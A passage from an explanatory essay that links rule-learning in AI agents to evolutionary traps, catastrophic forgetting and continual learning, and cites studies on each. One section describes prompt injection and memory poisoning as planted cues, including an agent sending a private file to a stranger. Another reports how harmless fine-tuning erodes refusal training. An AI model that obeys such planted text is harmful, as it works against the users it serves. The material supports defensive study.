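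The first violation comes much sooner, because the chance of one rises with every exposure and these chances add up. If an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, a violation becomes more likely than not after 12 exposures in the first case and 37 in the second, so ten times as much socialization delays it only about threefold. If 100 copies of the more deeply socialized agent run at once and the evaluator checks them all, a violation is likely by the fourth exposure.

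This protection also requires an agent that gives old experience as much weight as new. If an agent with finite memory moves a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome each time, seven task-only exposures are enough to reverse its disposition, however long its socialization lasted. But this agent does better when people's judgments change. The equal-weight learner can also hold on to bad habits. If task-only training comes first, people need about as many exposures to undo it as the training included.

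### How strong the prior should be

Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as the limit of a prior that grows ever stronger. The table shows the effect of increasing β when α = 1. In the second and third columns, the rule is right and people never reward breaking it. In the last column, the rule is partly mistaken because people reward completing the task 5 percent of the time.

| Prior strength, β | Expected violations in 139 decisions | Task-only exposures needed to reverse 100 rewards for following the rule | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 encounters if the rule is partly mistaken |
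|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 199 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | Never reversed | 0.1% |

A strong prior makes an agent resist good corrections as well as bad training. Near-certainty that a rule has no exceptions provides much less resistance. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that begins 99 percent sure that people never reward breaking the rule, and otherwise has the weakest prior in the table. It would commit only 0.010 violations on average in 139 decisions, about as few as the agent with β = 10,000. But a single reward for breaking the rule ends its certainty, and 100 exposures then reverse its disposition. Two agents that behave almost identically before release can therefore differ a hundredfold in how well they resist later training.

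The survival figures depend on the match-or-die rule from bet-hedging theory, under which copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no successors. A developer probably wouldn't discard a model for wrongly refusing one request. Brennan and colleagues show that if refusing agents leave some successors, always refusing can be the best policy even when a rule has occasional exceptions. An agent could then always follow the rule until it had seen enough exceptions to justify a change.

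They recommend prohibitions for particular situations where the right conduct is well established and violations are very harmful, and learning where judgments are uncertain or may change. By a prohibition, they mean that the probability of the forbidden action is exactly zero. If a single violation can end a deployment, only a prohibition guarantees that none will occur. A written instruction can't guarantee this, so developers might have to enforce the prohibition outside the model, for instance with software that blocks the action.

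Canalized populations can resolve the trade-off by accumulating hidden differences that later help them adapt, but this model includes no such differences among copies. Copies under a prohibition all refuse, which leaves selection no variation to act on, so someone has to remove the rule if it is wrong.

### Tests in small neural networks

Real AI models don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in 144 simulated situations. The networks' inputs were the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule. In 60 of the situations, people never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which choice people would reward, and others learned to repeat their own rewarded choices. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed examples from their whole history. Each network encountered each situation about 139 times under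 human rewards and then about 21 times under task-only rewards.

By the end of task-only training, the predicting network with full replay broke the rule 12 percent of the time in those 60 situations, close to the counting learner's 13 percent. Predicting networks without replay broke it more than 97 percent of the time after only three or four exposures to each situation. When task-only training came first, replay had the opposite effect. The predicting network with replay still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after long human training, while the one without replay dropped below that level almost immediately.

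The network that repeated its own rewarded choices and replayed its history resisted task-only training completely. But when the researchers doubled the task's value, taking it beyond anything in training, this network chose the task 69 percent of the time, although the rule was as serious as before. The predicting network with replay did so only 9 percent of the time. Evidently, an agent can resist retraining and still fail to apply a rule in new situations.

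These networks had only two choices, received accurate feedback, and could not ask for clarification or manipulate their evaluator. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on a language model, but they have not yet done so. They would apply human training and task-only training in both orders, with and without replay.

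## Evolutionary traps

An inherited response can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Males of the giant jewel beetle, an Australian species, recognize females by size, red-brown color and bumpy surface. A type of squat brown beer bottle had the same color and a band of bumps around its base. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), males mobbed discarded bottles and ignored fertile females nearby.

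Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, introduced the term evolutionary trap for cases like this, in which a sudden change caused by humans separates a cue from the outcome it used to predict. Three conditions have to hold:

- The cue still attracts the animal.
- Following the cue now leads to a poor outcome.
- A better option is available.

The last condition excludes animals that live badly because they have nowhere better to go. If the choice is about where to live, biologists call the trap an ecological trap.

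Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, distinguish two degrees of trap. In an equal-preference trap, the animal is as likely to choose the worse option as the better one, so cue reliability has dropped to chance. In a severe trap, the animal prefers the worse option, so cue reliability is below chance and the animal would do better to choose at random.

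A change in the cue, in the outcome or in both can create a trap. Robertson and Hutto imagine a bird that chooses where to nest by how green the plants look, because green plants usually have plenty of insects. If foresters spray part of the forest with insecticide, the sprayed part looks as good as the rest but has less food, so the bird falls into an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird prefers the sprayed part and the trap is severe.

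### Bottles, roads and forest edges

The experiment behind the famous beetle example was small. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes the original report by Gwynne and Rentz, who put four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes two of them had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted bottles. None left until the researchers removed them, and Gwynne and Rentz saw one male stay on a bottle while ants bit him. The manufacturer later removed the bumps from the bottles, which ended the trap.

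Mayflies provide better data. Adults live only a short time and normally lay their eggs on water, but some lay them on dry roads. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those laid on a road die. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, tested what attracts mayflies by laying sheets of different materials on a road beside a creek near Budapest. In one evening, they made fourteen 30-second counts of how many mayflies of one species landed on a 10-centimeter square of each sheet. The totals were 530 on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminum foil.

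The black plastic polarized reflected light more strongly than the other sheets. The degree of polarization was 55 percent for the black plastic, 31 percent for dry asphalt, 8 percent for the white plastic and 3 percent for the foil. Light reflected from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water. Darkness alone didn't attract the insects, since few landed on matt black cloth, and warmth didn't explain the difference because the sheets were all at the same temperature. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the reflected light was no longer horizontally polarized, it stopped attracting the mayflies.

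Robertson and Hutto class asphalt as a severe trap for mayflies. But the experiments compared sheets on the road with each other and did not offer the insects a direct choice between road and creek. The preference for asphalt over water is inferred from the polarization of the light, which was strong and even on the road but patchy on the rippling creek. The evidence for dragonflies is more direct, because they choose pools of waste oil even when water is nearby, and die in the oil.

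Indigo buntings can be caught in a severe trap. In an experiment by Weldon and Haddad, clearings with more forest edge attracted older males, which were also more likely to return the next year. But birds that nested near the edges raised fewer young, probably because edges attract predators as well. Chestnut-collared longspurs seem to be in an equal-preference trap, since they settled in fields of an introduced plant just as early as in native grassland but bred less successfully in those fields.

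Traps are hard to prove. Of 45 papers presented or cited as evidence of ecological traps, Robertson and Hutto found only five that showed both the preference and the harm. Many of the others inferred preference from crowding, but a habitat may be crowded because dominant animals have driven the rest out of a better one. By 2019, Robertson and Blumstein had listed 43 papers that demonstrated traps, in 100 species. About half of those species were threatened with extinction, although this may be partly because conservation researchers tend to study rare animals.

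### A threshold on a cue

A simple model shows how a rule can be the best possible in one environment and harmful in the next. Suppose a female mayfly scores each site by how strongly it polarizes light, and lands if the score is above a threshold. The scores for water vary around an average of w and those for dry ground around a lower average of d, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of s. A fraction p of sites are water. Landing on water earns B, landing on dry ground loses C, and flying on earns nothing. The best threshold is

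x = (w + d)/2 + (s²/(w − d)) × ln((1 − p)C / (pB))

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second raises the threshold when water is rare or mistakes do serious harm, and lowers it when water is common or mistakes do little harm. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes how biologists use this reasoning, called signal detection theory, to predict how animals first respond to something new. For example, prey whose ancestors met very dangerous predators should flee readily from unfamiliar animals, including some harmless ones.

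When w = 30, d = 10, s = 5, B = C = 1, and water and dry sites are equally common, the best threshold is 20. The female then accepts 97.7 percent of water sites and 2.3 percent of dry ones, and gains an average of 0.48 per site.

Suppose the landscape also has roads, with an average score of 35 and the same variation, so that water, dry ground and road each make up a third of sites. Landing on a road also loses 1. With the old threshold, she accepts 99.9 percent of road sites, and her average falls to about −0.015, slightly worse than if she never landed. If she compares one water site with one road site and takes the higher score, she chooses the road 76 percent of the time, which is a severe trap. If roads had the same average score as water, she would choose them half the time, as in an equal-preference trap.

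Raising the threshold makes things worse. A threshold of 30 excludes half of the water sites but only 16 percent of the road sites, and the average falls to −0.11. She also needs an upper limit. If she accepted only scores between 20 and 32.5, she would average about 0.11 per site. But before roads existed, that limit would have made her reject almost a third of good water sites, so selection would have worked against it.

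People can also remove the trap by changing the cue. Solar panels polarize light, which attracts egg-laying insects, and Robertson and Blumstein report that adding a white grid to the panels eliminates the attraction.

### When learning frees an animal

A learner could in principle discover that roads are bad places to lay eggs, but it would have to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and connect that result to the cue. A mayfly cannot learn this because it dies after laying its eggs.

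Learning works best when feedback is quick and survivable. Cane toads are poisonous, and a large one can kill a northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial that hunts them. A small toad may only make the quoll ill, and quolls that survive such a meal then avoid large toads as well. Learning helps less when the experiences it requires are more dangerous. If an animal needs three bad experiences to learn and each has a 10 percent chance of killing it, about 73 percent of animals survive to use what they learned, compared with 12.5 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

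A delay between a choice and its outcome can prevent learning even when the animal survives. Many frogs leave a pond after laying their eggs. If the pond now dries up too early and the tadpoles die, the mother isn't there to see it, and she may choose the same kind of pond next year.

A learner can also mistake a lasting change for bad luck. Suppose a food source provided food on 90 percent of visits and has now stopped. At the old rate, three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times, so an animal has good reason to leave. If the old rate was 30 percent, it takes 20 failures to provide evidence as strong. Psychologists have found that animals do persist longer after irregular rewards, and they call this the partial reinforcement effect.

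Learning sometimes leads an animal into the trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat discarded fish, which takes little effort. The discards are poor food for their chicks, but the adult gets an immediate reward and has no obvious reason to stop. Avoiding a good new habitat can be just as persistent a mistake, because the animal never finds out that the habitat is good.

If individuals can't learn to escape a trap, the population has to evolve. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that it may become too small to survive before it adapts. Robertson and Blumstein cite a trap that wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly.

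### The cuckoo's hosts

Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of smaller birds. The cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and young out of the nest, and the host parents then feed a chick that soon looks nothing like their own. Some hosts are good at spotting cuckoo eggs, so their failure to recognize the chick is puzzling.

Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, proposed that cuckoo hosts may do better without learning to recognize their young. If parents learn what their young look like from their first brood, and a cuckoo takes over that nest, the only chick they see is the cuckoo. In later years they will accept cuckoos and reject any chick that looks different, including their own.

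A simplified calculation shows how much harm this does. Let q be the share of nests with a cuckoo and n the number of times a pair breeds. Parents that accept every chick raise a brood of their own whenever there is no cuckoo. Learners whose first brood is their own do better, because they can abandon later cuckoo chicks and breed again, which gains them a fraction v of a normal brood each time. Learners whose first chick is a cuckoo never raise any young. The average difference between learners and parents that accept every chick is

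q(1 − q)(n − 1)(v − 1)

This is negative whenever v is less than 1, no matter how common cuckoos are. With q = 0.2, n = 5 and v = 0.5, parents that accept every chick raise 4 broods on average, and learners raise 3.68. Learners would do as well only if abandoning a cuckoo chick were worth a whole brood, which is unlikely once the cuckoo has destroyed the host's own eggs.

Eggs are different because the first clutch usually contains the host's own eggs, even if a cuckoo has added one. A bird that learns from that clutch may accept cuckoo eggs later, but it won't reject its own. Lotem's argument also fits the fact that hosts recognize foreign chicks mostly in species where those chicks grow up alongside the host's own.

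This may not be why cuckoo hosts accept the chicks, though. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that the model applies only if recognition is learned. In many host species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs, and researchers have usually found no effect of the female's age on rejection. Grim prefers the explanation that hosts that reject most cuckoo eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so selection for recognizing one is weak. Australian warblers called gerygones accept the eggs of the little bronze-cuckoo, but researchers have filmed them throwing live cuckoo chicks out of the nest. In one study they did so almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, in time to save their own young.

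Birds can learn the wrong lesson from their first chicks. American coots use their first-hatched chicks as a standard for judging later ones. In 2010 Shizuka and Lyon reported that when they arranged for the first chicks to come from another pair, the parents discriminated against their own chicks.

### Planted cues in AI agents

An AI agent that reads emails, web pages or its own notes can fall into a similar trap. It receives the user's instructions as text, like everything else it reads. Developers train agents to follow text that looks like a legitimate instruction, so anyone who can add text to a page can try to make it look like one. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It meets the three conditions for a trap: the cue still triggers the response, following it no longer serves the user, and the agent could have ignored it and continued with its task. A trap can also arise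 without an attacker, for instance if an agent follows an outdated note.

The threshold model suggests why this is hard to fix by making agents more suspicious. If an attacker's planted text looks at least as much like an instruction as the user's actual instructions do, a more suspicious agent will start to ignore the user before it ignores the attacker.

Learning from experience may not help much either, because the harm is often hidden. If an agent sends a private file to a stranger, the task may still appear to have gone well. Persistent memory could make the problem worse, just as a first brood can mislead a cuckoo's host. An agent that checks new information against its notes might reject a correct statement because an attacker planted a false one in them earlier.

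An attacker who writes text for an AI agent can revise it after every failure. Asphalt doesn't change in response to the mayflies it attracts, so cuckoos are a closer comparison, since their eggs evolve to resemble those of their hosts. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts of the cuckoos with the best mimicry reject 60 to 100 percent of foreign eggs, while hosts of cuckoos with poorer mimicry reject at most 40 percent. This coevolution takes many generations, but people who set traps for pests can work faster. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) discusses how to design such traps.

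A low failure rate on a fixed set of planted texts therefore gives only limited reassurance. If an agent followed one such text in 100, an attacker who tried 100 different ones would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. An attacker who learned from each failure could expect to do better.

The mayfly model shows the same problem. Accepting only scores between 20 and 32.5 gave the female some protection from roads whose scores averaged 35. An adversary who knew this rule could build a surface that averaged about 26, near the middle of the range. The female would then accept 79 percent of the false sites and 67 percent of the real water. To do better, she would need information that the adversary can't imitate. For an AI agent, one alternative is a prohibition enforced outside the model, which limits the damage regardless of what the text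 contains.

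## Learning new tasks without losing old ones in neural networks

If an AI agent keeps following instructions planted in text it reads, its developer can train it to ignore them. But that training changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so it may damage those abilities. This is one form of the stability-plasticity dilemma, the conflict in a learning system between acquiring new knowledge and keeping old knowledge. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg described the dilemma around 1980, when he asked how a brain can keep learning without erasing its memories.

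In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the old ones. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting.

### Why a network forgets

At each gradient step in a network's training, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces that error. The calculation does not include examples from earlier tasks.

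A network with two inputs and two weights can lose an old task by learning a new one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 for the inputs (1, 0), and the network has solved it with the weights (1, 0). Task B requires an output of 3 for the inputs (1, 1), but these weights give 1. Both weights affect the output equally in task B, so gradient steps raise them equally until they reach (2, 1). The network now solves task B, but its output for task A has risen from 1 to 2. The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training on task B didn't reach those weights because task B's error doesn't depend on the output for task A.

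Mixing examples of both tasks would solve the problem, but the developer would have to keep the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that doesn't need it, called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffest for the weights that performance on task A depends on most.

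In the example, task A uses only w₁, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Training then leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 2, which solves both tasks. If equally stiff springs held both weights, with λ = 2, training would end at (1.5, 0.5) and get both tasks wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew on neuroscience for their method, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses enlarge and stay enlarged while it learns other things. If experimenters reverse the enlargement, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their method on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10 because the network kept forgetting old games as it learned new ones. With the penalty, it learned to play several games.

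### Forgetting in language models

Developers usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA fine-tuning. Mixing in text similar to the model's original training data and mildly penalizing changes to its predictions reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the model learned the new material just as well. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned slightly less.

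Forgetting also varies with the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives rewards for good ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning achieved similar results on new tasks with less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task. In a small network, both methods caused the same amount of forgetting at a given KL divergence, which suggests that forgetting depends on how far the model's behavior has moved, not on the method itself.

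*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but in its analysis of a simplified case, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting if the model starts with a single cluster of behaviors. Reinforcement learning has the advantage when there are several clusters, which is probably closer to a language model's situation. These results fit Dong and colleagues' finding that a student model kept its other abilities better when it learned from its own answers than from its teacher's.

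### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. They detect forgetting by testing the network on an old task, and loss of plasticity by checking whether it learns a new task as well as it used to, or as well as a newly initialized network.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested image networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. It classified up to 88 percent correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a simple linear model, and with some settings it did worse.

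In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept training it on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first, it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch at each stage, but after 40 kinds its accuracy relative to theirs began to fall, and by the end it was 5 percent less accurate than they were.

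In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With a standard algorithm, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps. A learner's behavior affects the data it receives, so that data can keep changing while the environment stays the same.

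Dohare and colleagues observed three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

- **Inactive units.** Many units almost never responded to any input. In common designs, a unit whose output is always zero receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.
- **Growing weights.** The weights became larger, so a step of a given size changed them proportionally less.
- **Reduced rank.** Rank measures roughly how many independent features the units provide. When many units respond alike, the network has fewer features from which to build a solution to a new task.

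Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but occasionally resets its least useful units. It tracks each unit's usefulness, u, with a running average:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum covers the weights on its outgoing connections. A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes. The algorithm then doesn't reset the unit again for a while, because its usefulness starts at zero. Resets are rare, with about one every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units in the experiment with 100 kinds of object.

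Continual backpropagation prevented loss of plasticity in both image experiments and, with a small penalty on large weights, kept the robot improving. Dohare and colleagues compare it to variation and selection in evolution, and conclude that sustained learning needs a source of randomness in addition to gradient steps. Their results don't fully support this conclusion, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also preserved plasticity over 5,000 image tasks. That penalty worked less well for the robot on a floor that didn't change, where it made the weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking.

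### Loss of plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

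The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. The larger ones at first became better at it, because knowing other languages helped, and declined later. The 83-million-parameter model, for example, began to decline after the seventh cycle. The decline was small enough that differences between the training languages could obscure it. It began after about T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters:

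T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 80 trillion for one with 100 billion. The larger model, however, would be over 300 times the size of any in the experiment. Increasing size seems to postpone the decline without preventing it, though perhaps for long enough that it rarely occurs in the ordinary training of the largest models.

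Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. None of the internal changes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured explained the decline in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew while learning was still improving. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle although learning kept getting worse. Inactive units and large weights may therefore be symptoms of the decline as well as causes of it.

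In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model kept improving during pretraining, its initial training. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3 percent lower on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. In smaller models, a change of a given size to the weights did more damage to existing knowledge after longer pretraining, so the effect includes forgetting as well as loss of plasticity.

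Developers can preserve some plasticity during pretraining through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and is usually set to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tried other settings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with stronger weight decay generally learned the new tasks better, sometimes even when they had done worse in pretraining. For one model with long pretraining, 0.1 gave the best pretraining score, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A developer who chooses a model by its pretraining score may therefore pick one that learns less well later.

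### The dilemma with frozen weights

An agent can also learn by changing its instructions or notes while its weights stay frozen. This protects what the weights contain, but the agent can still overwrite what it has learned in its notes.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions or notes, four changed its weights, and two compressed information for later use. In the domain-shift test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each.

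GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the steadiest method. It fine-tunes the model with its previous version as the teacher, so that each version stays close to the last. Only SDFT finished with scores at or above their starting levels in all three subjects. The compression methods forgot less than prompt rewriting but also learned little.

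Staying close to an earlier version is less helpful when facts change. In a test based on monthly copies of Wikipedia, SDFT struggled to learn new facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but also lost some unchanged ones. Much of this apparent conflict between new and old facts came from the data, because many of the "changes" were only reformatting. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost unchanged facts, though it still didn't learn the new ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, learned some new facts without losing old ones.

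The test of gradual drift used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020. The model trained on one year at a time and had to predict whether each company's share price would rise in the following 30 days. Accuracy on future years fell with prompt rewriting and GRPO but rose to about 62 percent with SDFT. This is weak evidence for SDFT because each year's test had only 50 reports, which puts 62 percent less than two standard errors above chance. The domain-shift results are clearer, but they also come from a single small model.

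Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, measured plasticity and stability separately in agents with frozen weights. Their agents, all based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, worked through blocks of 50 tasks, with one kind of task in each block. Nobody told the agents when the kind of task changed. The researchers used two scores, both in percentage points:

- **Plasticity** is how much accuracy on a kind of task has risen by the end of its own block, compared with the agent before any learning.
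- **Stability** is zero minus two losses: how far accuracy on a kind of task falls below its starting level before its block begins, and how much it falls between the end of that block and the end of the experiment. A perfect score is 0.

The table gives averages over four sequences of tasks.

| Method | What the agent changes | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
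| GEPA | A section of its prompt | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | A store of memories, from which it retrieves one per task | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | Its prompt, notes and control code | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA learned the most and was the least stable, which fits the stability-plasticity dilemma. But ReasoningBank had better average scores than Meta-Harness for both plasticity and stability, so the trade-off isn't strict, and a better design can improve both. Meta-Harness was stable in two of the sequences mainly because it tested its proposed changes and rejected at least half of them.

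A shared prompt can cause forgetting in much the same way as shared weights. In one sequence, the agent first handled requests with missing details, where it should ask the user a question. It then handled complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. GEPA first raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 points, but during training on the complete requests it rewrote the prompt to discourage questions. The share of incomplete requests in which the agent asked for details then fell from about 30 percent to 11 percent, and the accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points. In another sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections of advice about databases into one, and the agent lost its gain on one of the databases.

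Rules in a shared prompt can also lower an agent's accuracy on types of tasks it hasn't trained on yet. After two blocks of database tasks, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to explore before acting. This instruction led the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user, so its accuracy on incomplete requests fell by 6.8 points before it had trained on any.

ReasoningBank avoids rewriting by storing each memory separately and retrieving the one whose original task looks most like the current one. This prevented forgetting when the kinds of task were very different. But complete and incomplete requests use almost identical language, and by the end it retrieved a memory of a complete request for 52 percent of the incomplete ones. A water flea would have a similar problem if its predators smelled like harmless fish, because the same smell would occur in situations that call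 for different responses.

Mixing the tasks, which prevents forgetting in the two-weight network, did not help GEPA. When all four kinds of task in one sequence arrived in random order, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. Rules for different tasks still had to share the prompt's limited space.

### How harmless data can erode safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even if the new data contain nothing harmful. If the data include no requests that the model should refuse, losing the refusals doesn't increase the training error. Brennan and colleagues' small networks lost a learned rule after a few exposures to training that rewarded breaking it, whereas this fine-tuning doesn't reward harmful answers.

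Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) investigated which fine-tuning examples most damage a model's safety alignment. They took 15,000 harmless instruction-and-answer examples and calculated how strongly each would change the model's weights (the size of its gradient). They then fine-tuned copies of two models on different selections of 3,000 examples and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

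| Examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, such as the name of a category. A model that has learned to give full, careful answers has to change a lot to reproduce these. Training on these examples also made the models' outputs more like those from before safety training. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples partly reverse that training, although the gradients' directions provide modest direct evidence for this.

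They then fine-tuned models on four harmless datasets in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B and 44.2 percent on LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over the four stages. Training on only the fifth of examples with medium gradients reduced these rates to 10.2 and 18.3 percent. Some of this improvement came from using less data, since training on a random fifth also lowered the rates, to 31.1 and 31.9 percent.

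Elastic weight consolidation did not reliably preserve safety. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 17.4 percent on Qwen but only to 40.2 percent on LLaMA. On a second set of harmful requests, LLaMA did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning (31.0 percent versus 27.8 percent), while selecting medium gradients gave 5.0 percent. Limiting the size of each training step also helped little, so large steps alone don't explain the damage.

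Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the models scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks they were being trained on.

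## How well AI agents learn from experience

The experiments on agents with frozen weights each used a single model, so they could compare ways of learning but not models. Since June 2026, several groups have measured how much different models improve with practice. The improvement depends heavily on the task and on what the agent can retain between attempts.

### Separating learning from ability

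An agent can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Suppose one agent scores about 0.8 throughout, while another rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The first has the higher total, but only the second shows signs of learning, and its scores may have risen only because the later tasks were easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts every task fresh. The gain is the difference between the two rewards. An easy task raises both, so it doesn't look like learning. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

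normalized gain = (S − F) / (M − F)

Normalized gain is (S − F) / (M − F), where S is the average reward with experience, F is the average reward when starting fresh, and M is the maximum reward. If the maximum is 1, a system that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a normalized gain of 25 percent, and so does one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4.

Tasks used to test learning must also contain something worth learning. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, notes that a series of competition mathematics problems would be a poor test, because solving one need not help with the next. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compared ordinary sequences like this with sequences in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions. The sequences with reusable solutions showed the differences between memory designs more clearly. On ordinary sequences, memory often helped only a little and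 sometimes made results worse.

Continual Learning Bench has six kinds of task: fixing bugs in one codebase, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patient survival from a series of clinical studies, querying an unfamiliar database, playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasting furniture sales. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions and earns more by using fewer exploratory queries. The database stores some prices in cents and others in dollars, so an agent that remembers which are which can save queries. Halfway through, table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

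### What memory adds and what it costs

The simplest way to keep experience is to leave the full history in the model's input. Other systems select from it. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, ACE updates a playbook after each task, and a notepad holds what the model writes down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses its history as it grows. The table shows eight of the twelve combinations that Asawa and colleagues tested.

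| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
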